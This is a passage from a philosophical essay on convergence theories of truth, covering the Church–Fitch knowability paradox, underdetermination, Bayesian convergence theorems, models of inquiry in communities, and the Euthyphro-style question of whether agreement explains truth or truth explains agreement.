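2. Suppose that *p* and not K(*p*), for some particular claim *p*. Then *p* is a truth that nobody ever knows.
3. ◇K(*p* and not K(*p*)). This applies step 1 to the whole claim in step 2.
4. Now suppose, separately, K(*p* and not K(*p*)).
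5. K(*p*), and K(not K(*p*)). Someone who knows that two things are both so knows each of them.
6. K(*p*), and not K(*p*). People can know only what is true.
7. Not K(*p* and not K(*p*)). Step 6 is a contradiction, so the supposition in step 4 is false.
8. Not ◇K(*p* and not K(*p*)). Steps 4 to 7 used only logic and the nature of knowledge, so their result holds in every possible situation.
9. Not (*p* and not K(*p*)). Step 8 contradicts step 3, so the supposition in step 2 is false, whichever claim *p* is.
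10. If *p*, then K(*p*), for every claim *p*.

In the cake example, the claim in step 2 is "There were seven cakes on the tray, and nobody ever knows that there were." Nobody could know this, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. So if every truth of this kind could be known, there can be no such truths, and every truth must be known by somebody at some time. That is absurd, since people never count most things.

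Timothy Williamson calls the result an embarrassment to certain philosophers rather than a paradox, because it was never common sense that we can know every truth. Others find it paradoxical that the modest view that people *could* know every truth implies the wild view that they *do*. Either way, the result damages James's theory, which relies on step 1 in Fuhrmann's reconstruction. Wright relies on step 1 only for some subjects, so he can leave out claims about what people know.

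### Agreement in place of knowledge

The proof may not carry over to the convergence definition, because the definition is about acceptance and people can accept what is false. To check, we can replace "somebody at some time knows" with "people at some time agree", and compare ordinary agreement with the definition's lasting agreement on all the evidence.

| Step | Ordinary agreement | Final agreement on all the evidence |
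|---|---|---|
| People could agree on any truth (step 1) | Plausible, since people can agree on almost anything | Follows from the definition, if people could examine each claim as it requires |
| There are truths on which people never agree (step 2) | Yes | Yes |
| People who agree that two things are both so agree on each (step 5) | Yes, if they are minimally rational | Yes |
| What people agree on is true (step 6) | No | Follows from the definition |

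The proof breaks down at step 6 for ordinary agreement. The guests could all be confused enough to agree that there were seven cakes and that nobody ever agrees there were seven. They would be wrong, but no contradiction would follow.

Final agreement is different because, by definition, it is never mistaken. If people finally agreed that there were seven cakes and that people never finally agree that there were, both halves would have to be true. But their agreement on the first half would make the second false. So the proof works, and every truth must be one on which people at some time actually reach final agreement. A defender of the definition can reject the proof by denying that anyone could ever have all the evidence and arguments, but must then explain what people would agree on in impossible conditions.

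Müller and Stein (1996), in *Epistemic Theories of Truth*, examine the intermediate case of justified belief, using Wolfgang Künne's example. A tree has 99 blossoms just before a gust of wind blows some of them away, and nobody is ever justified in believing that it had 99. Künne thought nobody could be justified in believing both claims. Müller and Stein disagree, because a person might have some reason to think there were 99 and also some reason to think nobody has any such reason.

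But they argue that a defender of an epistemic theory needs the stronger principle that for every truth there is a possible situation in which it is still true and somebody is justified in believing it. With that principle the contradiction returns, even though justified beliefs can be false. If it is true that the tree has 99 blossoms and nobody is justified in believing so, the principle requires a possible situation in which somebody is justified in believing that the tree has 99 blossoms and nobody is justified in believing it.

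The argument also works without the assumption that what people believe is true. Suppose that rational people who believe something also believe that they believe it, and never believe both a claim and its denial. Then if they believe that they do not believe *p*, they do not believe *p*. Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, notes that this principle can replace the one about knowledge in step 6. It is reasonable to assume this principle holds for ideal inquirers, so changing "know" to "believe" does little to avoid the argument.

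### Restricting the principle

Most of the repairs change step 1 so that it no longer applies to the claim in step 3. Neil Tennant restricts it to claims that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes "*p*, and nobody ever knows that *p*" but keeps nearly every other claim. Michael Dummett restricts it to basic claims and defines the truth of compound claims by the truth of their parts, so that "*p* and *q*" is true when *p* is true and *q* is true. Müller and Stein suggest something similar for logically simple statements.

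Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig objected that Tennant had given no reason for his restriction except that it avoids the paradox. Tennant replied that philosophers often have to refine a principle in this way. He also thought that the important dispute was about truths that might be unknowable for reasons other than logic. That is a fair point, but his restricted principle still applies to "There were seven cakes on the tray", so he avoids the Church–Fitch result but still has to deal with lost facts.

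Müller and Stein have an independent reason for their restriction. We understand a compound claim by understanding its parts and how they fit together. We can therefore understand a very long list of unrelated claims even if nobody could ever be in a position to judge them all at once. Künne's claim about the tree is similar, since each half could be justified separately. Müller and Stein admit that logically simple claims may not be the easiest to know, so the restriction needs more work.

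Williamson attacked Tennant's restriction with a different claim. Suppose that a fragment of Roman pottery lies at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it, and let *n* be the number of books now on his desk. Consider this claim:

*There is a fragment at that spot, and if anybody ever knows that there is, then* n *is even.*

The claim is true, because nobody ever knows about the fragment and a plain "if … then" with a false first part is true. Knowing it seems to involve no contradiction, so Tennant's principle implies that somebody could know it. But in any situation where somebody knew it, somebody would know about the fragment, so *n* would be even. A number that is even in one situation is even in all of them, so *n* is even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" proves that *n* is odd.

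Tennant answered that if *n* is 13, knowing the claim would imply that 13 is even, which is a contradiction, so his restriction excludes the claim. The reply works if arithmetic counts as logic, though it has the odd result that the number of books on a desk determines which claims about pottery the principle covers.

A further argument, by Brogaard and Salerno, is more troublesome for the convergence definition because it applies to anyone who also holds the converse, that whatever people could know is true. If there were seven cakes, somebody could know it. Brogaard and Salerno assume that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, so somebody could know that somebody knows there were seven. By the converse, it is then true that somebody knows there were seven, even if nobody ever does. Tennant excludes neither the claim that there were seven cakes nor the claim that somebody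 knows it. Inquirers who had settled the number of cakes would also accept that somebody had settled it, and the definition would make this true although nobody ever did.

Fan, who proposed a more recent repair, thinks many of the earlier ones can be accused of having no motive beyond blocking the paradox. He wants a repair that also answers a puzzle due to Lloyd Humberstone. Suppose that for every truth, either Ann or Ben knows it. Then one of them knows every truth, because if Ann did not know some truth *p*, and Ben did not know some truth *q*, neither would know the truth "*p* and *q*". The same is true of any finite number of inquirers.

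Fan blocks both arguments by denying that two propositions always combine into a third. He regards propositions as things that people can grasp, and suggests that some combinations may be beyond anyone's grasp. This could well be true of enormously long combinations, but it is much less plausible for the short ones that the Church–Fitch proof uses, since readers can easily grasp "There were seven cakes, and nobody ever knows that there were."

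### Changing the logic

In 1982 Williamson pointed out that the last step of the proof relies on classical logic. From step 9 we can show that if *p*, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows *p*. To conclude that somebody knows *p*, we have to cancel the two negatives. Intuitionistic logic, which mathematicians developed for the view that a mathematical claim is true when there is a proof of it, does not allow this. So its followers do not have to say that every truth is known by somebody.

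*Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) argues that there was never a paradox for intuitionists, and that there seems to be one only when their notion of truth is misread classically. This defence has some force in mathematics, where the idea that truth consists in proof at least makes sense, but it fits cakes and coins much less well. From step 9 an intuitionist can still show that if nobody ever knows that *p*, then *p* is not the case. Nobody ever knows that the coin that went back into the pocket landed heads, so it did not land heads. But nobody ever knows that it did *not* land heads either, so it is not the case that it did not. These conclusions contradict each other.

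Philip Percival published this argument in 1990. A coin illustrates it better than an unsolved mathematical problem, because somebody may still solve the problem.

An intuitionist must therefore deny that there is any question nobody ever settles. Williamson suggested that they could still say that not every question gets settled. The two claims are consistent because, in intuitionistic logic, "not every question gets settled" does not imply that some question never does. Kvanvig asks why anyone should replace the ordinary statement, that some questions never get settled, with this weaker one. His objection is reasonable in a case like the coin in somebody's pocket.

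J. C. Beall proposed a more drastic change, to a logic in which some contradictions can be true. He thinks the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence" is separate evidence for a true contradiction. If somebody knew it, it would be true, and so nobody would know it. This proves that nobody knows it, which is what the sentence says, so we seem to know it after all. If people can both know and not know something, step 6 no longer refutes the supposition in step 4. But most philosophers would rather give up the principle that people could know every truth than accept true contradictions.

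### Rephrasing the principle

Dorothy Edgington argued in 1985 that the principle should distinguish the situation in which people know something from the situation that their knowledge is about. Someone watching a card game can know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it, because the watcher is not one of the players. In Edgington's version, if *p* is actually true, then somebody in some possible situation could know that *p* is true in the actual one. In a situation slightly different from ours, a guest who counted the cakes might know that in ours there were seven and nobody ever found out.

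This avoids the contradiction, because nobody in our situation has to know the number. It also resembles James's reply to lost facts, which relied on what somebody at the party would have found. Williamson objected that the guest has no way to think about our situation in particular, because her word "actually" refers to her own situation and nothing connects her to ours. He also objected that Edgington's principle concerns only necessary truths, because whatever is true in our situation is necessarily true in that situation. The principle therefore leaves out truths like "There were seven cakes on the tray", which are not necessary.

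Edgington later defended her principle for cases in which the possible knower's situation shares the relevant causal history with ours. Suppose the two situations are alike until nine o'clock, when the guest looks at the tray in hers but not in ours. She can think, "If I had not looked just now, there would still have been seven cakes, and nobody would ever have known." This seems to be a thought about our situation, and she might well have good reason to believe it, for example if the other guests were leaving. But the defence requires someone who could have looked, and for much of the history of the universe there was nobody who could.

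## Would inquirers agree, and on one answer?

Nobody can now find out how many cakes were on the tray, because the evidence is gone. Inquirers might also fail to agree when they have all the evidence, because it fits several theories equally well or because they read it differently. Under the convergence definition, a claim is true only if all inquirers would come to accept it, so its defenders need a reason to expect agreement on a single answer.

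### Rival theories that fit all the evidence

Quine objected to Peirce's idea of a limit in a 1960 book, where he also doubted that inquiry would lead to a single answer. In a passage that Legg quotes, he wrote that we have no reason to suppose that everything our senses will ever register, "even unto eternity", favours one scientific system over all possible others.

Sceptics have long argued in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of René Descartes, who supposed that an all-powerful demon might be causing all his experiences, which would be just the same as if rocks and trees had caused them. A less extreme example comes from physics. Isaac Newton believed in absolute rest, but his laws have the same observable consequences whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting steadily in one direction. If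 those laws had been exactly right, no measurement could have shown which was the case.

In 1975 Quine proposed that every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it, agrees with it about everything observable, and is not merely a rewording of it. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, explains the last condition with Quine's example. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory, the new theory contradicts the old one, but only because it uses the names differently. Quine did not know whether his proposal was true.

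Johannesson proves it for a large class of theories. They must be consistent, their axioms must be ones that a mechanical procedure could list, and they must posit infinitely many things that nobody observes, such as numbers. General relativity qualifies if we write it out in the usual logical form, because it uses the real numbers. His construction has three steps:

1. Start with a theory that posits numbers. Write a rival that makes the same claims about "numbers*" and adds that there are no numbers. The two theories contradict each other and agree about everything observable, but so far they differ only in wording.
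2. Add to the rival some further objects, "numbers**", that obey ordinary arithmetic.
3. Add the claim that no number** encodes a proof of a contradiction in the rival as it stood after step 2. In effect, this is the claim that the rival is consistent.

Gödel proved that a consistent theory containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Johannesson uses a stronger form of this result to show that no translation of the rival's words turns all its claims into consequences of the original theory, so the two now differ in more than wording.

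This proves that rivals exist, but not that sensible inquirers would be divided between them. Hardly anyone would choose a theory with two extra kinds of number and no observable benefit. Johannesson points out that we can rewrite the rival so that its other claims depend on the numbers**, and then nobody can simply delete them. He also notes the argument that simplicity is no reason to think a theory true. Still, inquirers who share a taste for simplicity would agree, whether or not the taste is justified. Newton's case is harder for the convergence definition because the two theories are about equally simple.

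### No truth, many truths, or truth for a community

Suppose that Newton's laws are exactly right and that ideal inquirers never agree on whether the universe is at rest or drifting. The convergence definition then implies that neither claim is true. But all the inquirers accept that the universe is either at rest or drifting, so that claim is true although neither of its parts is. This result is easier to believe here than it was with the cakes, because nobody at any time or place could have detected a difference, and a follower of Peirce can reasonably doubt that there is one. The demon is a harder case, because if no evidence could settle whether trees or a demon cause our experiences, the definition implies that it is not true that there are trees.

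Anyone who wants to call both theories true has to weaken the definition, so that a claim is true if *some* thorough inquirers would permanently accept it. But then, by the rule that "p" is true if and only if p, the universe would be both at rest and drifting, which is a contradiction.

We can avoid the contradiction by making truth relative, so that each community's claim is true for that community. But then the two communities no longer disagree, because each can accept that the other's claim is true for the other. This gives up much of what made the final opinion attractive, since Peirce took agreement on the speed of light as a sign that the speed does not depend on who measures it.

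Another option is to define competent inquirers as preferring simpler theories. If rest counts as simpler than drifting, they would all accept that the universe is at rest, and their agreement would make it true. But a definition of truth shouldn't guarantee that the world is as simple as the evidence allows.

### Why shared evidence should bring people together

Bayesian statisticians and philosophers represent opinions as probabilities. A person starts with a prior for each claim and revises it by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by how much better it predicts the new evidence than its rival does. Suppose that a coin lands heads either 70 or 50 per cent of the time, and that 100 tosses give 70 heads. That result is about 3,745 times as likely if the rate is 70 per cent. Three people with different priors for the 70 per cent rate would end up as follows:

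| Prior | After 7 heads in 10 tosses | After 70 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99997 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two people still disagree sharply after ten tosses but hardly at all after a hundred. The third never changes his mind, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind. Suppose that two people see the same endless sequence of evidence and that neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks has a chance of happening. Then, with probability 1, their forecasts of the rest of the evidence become arbitrarily close. As Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) explain in *Change My View?*, the theorem therefore does not apply to dogmatic people like the third one in the table. A defender of the convergence definition can reasonably exclude them too, since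 someone whom no evidence could move is not a competent inquirer.

However, the people who agree may all be wrong. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, the standard results about reaching the truth apply only if the assumptions built into the prior are correct. Suppose that the coin really lands heads 60 per cent of the time, which none of the three considered possible, and that 10,000 tosses give 6,000 heads. The evidence then favours 50 per cent over 70 by about 42 billion to one, so the first two people agree with near certainty on 50 per cent. Defenders of the convergence definition can reply that somebody could suggest 60 per cent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of it.

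Robert Aumann proved in a 1976 paper that two people with the same prior must have the same opinion if their opinions are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for a claim is *a* and Ben's is *b*, and let *M* be everything that is common knowledge between them. Anything Ann could have seen that is compatible with *M* would give her the probability *a*. The probability of the claim given *M* alone is the average over these possibilities, so it is also *a*. The same reasoning for Ben gives *b*. Since they share a prior, the claim has only one probability given *M*, so *a* and *b* are equal.

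Agreement of this kind can leave evidence unused. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Each thinks the probability that the coins match is one half, and telling each other so doesn't change either estimate. They agree, but if they showed each other their coins, they would know whether the coins match.

The martingale convergence theorem concerns a single person. A martingale is a changing quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, and a Bayesian's probability for a claim is a martingale. The person with a prior of 0.1 gives the next toss a 52 per cent chance of landing heads. Heads would raise her probability to about 0.135, and tails would lower it to 0.0625. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is exactly 0.1, her current probability.

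With probability 1, her probability for the claim settles toward a single value. If it kept falling below 0.3 and rising above 0.7, someone could repeatedly buy bets on the claim from her at the low price and sell them back at the high one, although she thought every price fair. If the infinite sequence of evidence would determine whether the claim is true, her probability settles at 1 when the claim is true and at 0 when it is false, again with probability 1. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, calls this the convergence to the truth theorem.

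### Certain of one's own success

In these theorems, "with probability 1" refers to the person's own prior. The convergence to the truth theorem shows that people who reason in this way expect to reach the truth, which is weaker than showing that they will. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this is a fault in the whole approach, because it makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

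In one of Belot's examples, we see a sequence of zeros and ones one digit at a time and have to decide whether it encodes a rational number, which it does exactly when the digits eventually repeat a pattern forever. No finite stretch of digits can settle this, since a pattern may begin or break off later. Somebody could therefore show us a repeating pattern until we were nearly sure that the number was rational, then irregular digits until we were nearly sure it was not, and so on. If we always remain open to changing our minds, such sequences will keep our opinion swinging forever. Belot shows that they are typical by one mathematical standard, yet the theorem requires us to be certain in advance that we will not meet one.

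Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that Belot's argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who reject the rule may doubt their own success. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that Belot's demands are self-defeating because they require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. They take modesty to mean letting new facts settle disputes. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never made demands that strong, and that a better version of his argument survives.

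Huttegger extends the standard theory. He imagines a sequence of coin tosses longer than any ordinary number, of which a finite person can see only the part that ordinary numbers reach. Consider the claim that the *last* toss lands heads. Someone who thinks the coin is fair gives this a probability of one half however many tosses she sees, and she may be sure that she will never get closer to the truth. She expects her opinion to approach the truth exactly when she thinks that the tosses beyond her reach would tell her nothing more about the claim, as she may well think when the claim is about the long-run share of heads. In every case, the original theorem still guarantees that her opinion will not make endlessly many noticeable swings.

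This answers the charge of arrogance well, since people can now be as modest as the question warrants. But it does little to help the convergence definition. Whether someone expects to reach the truth depends on her own view of how much ordinary evidence can show, and the definition requires inquirers to reach it whatever they expect.

### Agreeing on the evidence but not on what it shows

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about forecasts of further evidence, and people can agree on those while disagreeing about what lies behind them. Suppose Ann and Ben both think a coin is equally likely to land heads 70 per cent of the time or 30 per cent of the time. They never see the coin, but a reporter tells them the result of each toss. Ann gives a probability of 0.9 to the reporter being truthful and 0.1 to his reversing every result, and Ben gives the opposite probabilities. Over many years, about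 70 per cent of the reports are "heads". Ann and Ben both come to expect the same of future reports, but Ann becomes about 90 per cent confident that the coin favours heads, and Ben about 90 per cent confident that it favours tails.

A truthful reporter with a 70 per cent coin would be just as likely to produce these reports as a reversing reporter with a 30 per cent coin. Ann's probability that the rate is 70 per cent therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and both stay there. They began with the same opinion of the coin, saw the same evidence and reasoned perfectly. They also both end up forecasting that 70 per cent of the remaining reports will be "heads".

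The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied disagreements of this kind and found that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can leave people disagreeing permanently. In a later paper, Nielsen and Stewart argued against what they called the "optimistic thesis", the expectation that rational people who get the same evidence will resolve their disagreements.

Freeborn and colleagues think something similar happens in politics. In September 2018 Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee for the United States Supreme Court, gave conflicting testimony to a Senate committee. In polls, the share of people who believed Ford rose from 32 to 45 per cent after the hearing, and the share who believed Kavanaugh rose from 26 to 33 per cent. Among Democrats, 73 per cent believed Ford, and among Republicans, 74 per cent believed Kavanaugh. In Freeborn's earlier model,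 each person has a web of linked beliefs, including beliefs about which sources are reliable, and the same evidence can push two rational people in opposite directions. The polls fit the model but hardly confirm it, because party loyalty alone would have produced the same figures.

A defender of the convergence definition can reply that Ann and Ben do not have all the evidence. Either of them could watch a few tosses and see whether the reporter was reversing the results. That reply seems right about coins and perhaps about testimony, but it doesn't work for the drifting universe, where there is no further evidence to gather.

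### Communities that stop looking too soon

Inquirers' opinions also influence which evidence they collect. In computer models published from 2007 onwards, the philosopher Kevin Zollman had scientists choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each used whichever method currently seemed better and shared the result with neighbours in a network. Well-connected communities tended to learn faster but were more likely to settle on the worse method.

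Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients. A new one cures either 60 or 40 per cent, and in fact it cures 60. Four doctors each think the new one has a 0.6 probability of being better, so each tries it on ten patients. One doctor is unlucky and cures three, and the others cure five each.

If all four share their results, they see 18 cures and 22 failures, and everyone's probability falls to 0.23. They all return to the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one. They agree, they have considered all the evidence they have, and they will not change their minds because they have stopped looking for more.

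Now suppose the doctors sit in a ring and each hear only from the two beside them. The unlucky doctor and her neighbours give up the new treatment. The doctor opposite her has heard of 15 cures in 30 patients, which is neutral, so he keeps using it. If he cures six patients in each of his next two groups of ten, his neighbours' probability climbs back to 0.6 and they start using it again. After the first round of trials, all four doctors give up the new treatment about 7 per cent of the time if everyone shares results, but less than 4 per cent in the ring. The difference would matter much less if the new treatment cured nine patients in ten, because bad luck would then rarely hide its advantage.

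Under the convergence definition, what the doctors agreed on is not true, since more trials would overturn it. But the example shows that lasting agreement can be a misleading sign that inquiry has reached its limit.

People may also pay attention only to those who already think much as they do. Kurz and Rambau (2018), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, study a model in which opinions are numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, each person adopts the average of all opinions within a set distance of their own. In one example, with that distance set at 0.1, twelve people start spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, with two at each end and two in the middle. After three steps they form five groups, at about 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75, and their opinions never change again.

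The result changes if some people are also drawn towards the truth, which the model represents as a fixed number. Kurz and Rambau prove that all these truth seekers eventually reach it, however weakly it attracts them, as long as the attraction doesn't fade towards zero. Other people may pull them away from it for a long time, and some of those people may never reach it themselves. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks evidence steadily influences inquirers. But in this model, as in Condorcet's, the correct answer is fixed before anyone forms an opinion.

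### Truth as probability in the limit

*Probabilist Antirealism* (Douven, Horsten and Romeijn 2010) uses the Bayesian account of opinion to turn Peirce's idea into an exact definition. Its inquirers obey the laws of probability and revise their opinions by Bayes's rule. They start by giving every claim that logic alone does not settle a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so none of them rules out a claim that might be true.

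They treat observation and theory differently. An observation claim, such as "There is a chair in the study", is true if and only if any inquirer would give it a probability of 1 in circumstances good enough for judging it. For a basic theoretical claim, such as that a particular particle has a negative charge, the definition is:

*A basic theoretical claim is true if and only if every rational inquirer's probability for it approaches 1 as the accepted observations accumulate.*

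The claim is false if every inquirer's probability approaches 0, and otherwise it has no definite truth value. The rules of a three-valued logic then determine the truth values of compound claims.

The definition avoids several earlier difficulties. It no longer requires Putnam's good conditions for judging theories, and such conditions are hard to imagine for "All ravens are black". Plantinga's argument doesn't apply, because it requires the claim that conditions are good to fall under a definition with a "would" in it. Here only observation claims do, and the claim that conditions are good is not one. The Church–Fitch proof doesn't apply either, because it starts from the assumption that every truth could be known, which the definition doesn't imply.

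"Mary is blushing" causes more trouble, because she may not be blushing now but would blush if anyone looked at her. Douven and colleagues reply that the relevant situation may be one in which she does not notice the observer. They also say that anti-realists can make no sense of a sentence having a truth value apart from our capacity to recognise it, but this argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who is not already an anti-realist.

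Under this definition, the order in which inquirers learn the same observations may also affect which theories are true. Douven and colleagues accept this and think it should not bother an anti-realist, but it departs a long way from Peirce, who held that investigators could start from anywhere and still reach the same opinion.

Timothy Williamson pointed out another difficulty, which concerns general claims. An inquirer might examine an endless line of ravens and become certain of each in turn that it is black, while growing ever more confident that a later one is not. Her probability for "All ravens are black" would then approach 0. If a general claim is true whenever all its instances are, then "All ravens are black" is true, although inquiry makes her ever surer that it is false. We could instead apply the limit directly to general claims, but then "All ravens are black" would be false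 while all its instances were true.

The main question is whether enough claims would have a truth value. Douven and colleagues admit that their rules of rationality are too weak to guarantee that different inquirers' probabilities will converge. If the rate at which the coin lands heads counts as a theoretical matter, a claim about that rate would have no truth value, given Ann and Ben's opinions of 0.9 and 0.1.

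Douven and colleagues find some reassurance in a theorem that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. If every two possible ways for things to be differ in some observable respect, the theorem implies that probabilities almost surely approach 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods, whatever the priors. That assumption rules out rival theories that fit all possible evidence. In 2010 it was an open question whether such rivals are common, and many scientific realists doubted that they are. Johannesson's later proof makes the assumption harder to defend, though few inquirers would take the rivals he constructs seriously.

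### What changes minds in an online forum

Freeborn and colleagues also studied what persuades real people. On the internet forum Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and a poster who has changed their mind awards the persuasive reply a badge. The study used 3,051 posts with 293,297 comments. A language model sorted the replies by whether they used each of ten strategies, and the researchers then estimated how each strategy was related to winning a badge. Positive numbers mean that a reply with that strategy was more likely to win one:

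| Strategy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 |

The effects of the other five strategies, which included citing authorities and appealing to emotion, were too small to distinguish from chance.

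The figure for logic and evidence is the most surprising and one of the least secure. A result that strong would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred, and the researchers tested ten strategies. They add that the category may include replies that mentioned evidence without using it well. The other figures are clearer, but they do not prove that conceding a point changes people's minds, since repliers may concede more often to posters who are already wavering. The researchers also asked language models to predict halfway through a discussion whether the poster would award a badge. Even after an adjustment, the predictions scored slightly worse than the study's reference forecast.

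A badge records that someone changed their mind, but not whether the new opinion was better. If tone and tact affect what people come to accept, a group's eventual agreement will depend partly on who was polite. The phrase "all the evidence and arguments" in the convergence definition is meant to exclude this influence. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that politeness may help people take in evidence they would otherwise dismiss. If so, an ideal discussion would need some politeness, and Habermas's rules about who may speak would not be enough.

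### Rejecting the assumption that people converge

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* that we should stop assuming convergence. They use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would end up with one correct set of beliefs, values or plans.

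They find this assumption behind much work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He called this our coherent extrapolated volition. It resembles the convergence definition applied to what we want, since both appeal to an idealised agreement that nobody has reached.

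Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption of convergence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians found they could replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Leibo and colleagues think we can likewise drop convergence and build an account of AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent. They would let communities shape the AI systems they use, within limits, and spread decisions about those systems over many overlapping authorities. Borrowing an image from Richard Rorty, they compare society to a quilt of different patches, held together by courts, customs and habits of compromise rather than by shared values.

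Their evidence is that some disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. People differ, for example, over whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, or rewards for effort. This seriously challenges Yudkowsky's proposal, and also Habermas's later view that a norm is right if everyone it affects would accept it in a fair discussion. If the people affected would never all accept any one of these ideas of fairness, then on Habermas's view none of the ideas is right.

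Leibo and colleagues extend the argument to factual questions, claiming that what counts as good evidence depends on norms that vary between cultures, as manners do. They cite research on people who rely on traditional techniques without understanding why they work. But this research shows how beliefs spread, not what people would conclude if they investigated. A community may prepare a food the same way for generations without knowing that this removes a poison, but a chemist from any culture can test whether it does. Leibo and colleagues themselves distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values. They also offer research findings as reasons for everyone to accept their view, which fits awkwardly with their claim that standards of evidence vary between cultures.

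### Whether anything could count against convergence

Defenders of the convergence definition can quickly answer this evidence of disagreement. The definition concerns what people would accept if they had all the evidence and arguments. Viewers of a Senate hearing and people who disagree about fairness have very little of either.

This answer makes it hard to see what could count against the claim that inquirers would converge. Russell asked in 1939 whether Peirce's claim was a generalisation from the history of research, optimism about human beings, a prophecy, or a guess about what would happen if scientists became ever cleverer. He concluded that on any reading it was "some very rash assertion". If Rorty is right that we could never tell whether a belief could still be overturned, no experience could confirm the claim. Nor could any experience confirm that people would disagree forever,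 because the next argument might lead them to agree. Leibo and colleagues say we should study whether human conversation tends towards the truth, not assume it, but nobody can observe the end of that conversation.

The claim can be partly tested, however. Nobody has a frictionless plane either, but physicists can polish a surface and find that a ball rolls further. Similarly, we can give people more time and better evidence, protect them from pressure, and see whether their opinions move closer together. Opinions on Mercier and Claidière's logic puzzles did so within minutes. If opinions on some question did not move as conditions improved, that would be some evidence that they never will. Leibo and colleagues appeal to this kind of evidence, and it deserves more weight than the quick answer gives it.

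A trend toward disagreement still doesn't settle whether inquirers would finally agree. Ann and Ben would disagree more and more over years of reports, then agree within a few minutes of looking at the coin. A trend toward agreement can also reverse, and the convergence definition depends on what inquirers would finally believe.

Legg defends the assumption of convergence by its results, arguing that people who expect a question to have a single answer are more likely to find the answer if there is one. This is plausible, since a doctor who thinks that two treatments are each right in their own way has little reason to run another trial. But the argument supports only acting on the assumption, which is the regulative hope that Hookway attributes to Peirce, while the convergence definition requires that inquirers really would agree.

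## Does agreement make a claim true, or does truth explain the agreement?

Suppose the earlier difficulties can all be solved, so that enough evidence always survives, inquirers always settle on one opinion, and that opinion is always right. A realist, who thinks that how things are does not depend on what anyone thinks, could then accept that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old if and only if inquirers would finally agree that it is. Someone who defines truth by convergence would accept this too, but the two would disagree about which side explains the other. The realist thinks inquirers would agree because the Earth is that old, while the convergence definition implies that the Earth is that old because they would agree.

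The classic version of this dispute is in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro tells Socrates that the pious is what the gods love. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, so some acts would be both pious and impious. Euthyphro then says that the pious is what *all* the gods love, which defines piety by the unanimous opinion of well-placed judges. Socrates asks, without offering a counterexample, whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

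Euthyphro answers that the gods love a pious act because it is pious, and Socrates shows him that this contradicts his definition of piety as what the gods love. A pot has the status of a carried thing because somebody carries it, not the other way round. Similarly, an act has the status of being loved by the gods because they love it. But on Euthyphro's answer, the act's piety comes first and gives them their reason for loving it. Piety and being loved by the gods are therefore different, even if exactly the same acts have both. Euthyphro could have said instead that an act is pious because the gods love it, but then its piety could not have been their reason for loving it.

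### Why the order matters

Russell's perfect library catalogue suggested that a match without exceptions does not tell us what something is. In 1994 the philosopher Kit Fine gave an example in which the match could not fail. In every possible situation, Socrates exists if and only if there is a set whose only member is Socrates. Yet the set exists because Socrates does, not the other way around. So even if the convergence definition held in every possible situation, the realist could still be right that truth explains the agreement.

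The order of explanation also affects what inquirers should do. A geologist who wants to know the Earth's age measures the lead in meteorites. If agreement made the answer true, it would seem more direct to work out what other geologists would finally accept, but if every geologist tried to do that, none of them would have anything to go on. Defenders of the definition can fairly reply that they are explaining what truth is, not how to look for it. They must still explain why studying rocks is a good way to discover what people would agree on. The realist's explanation is that rocks contain evidence of the Earth's age, and people who study them properly find it.

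### Explaining why geologists agree

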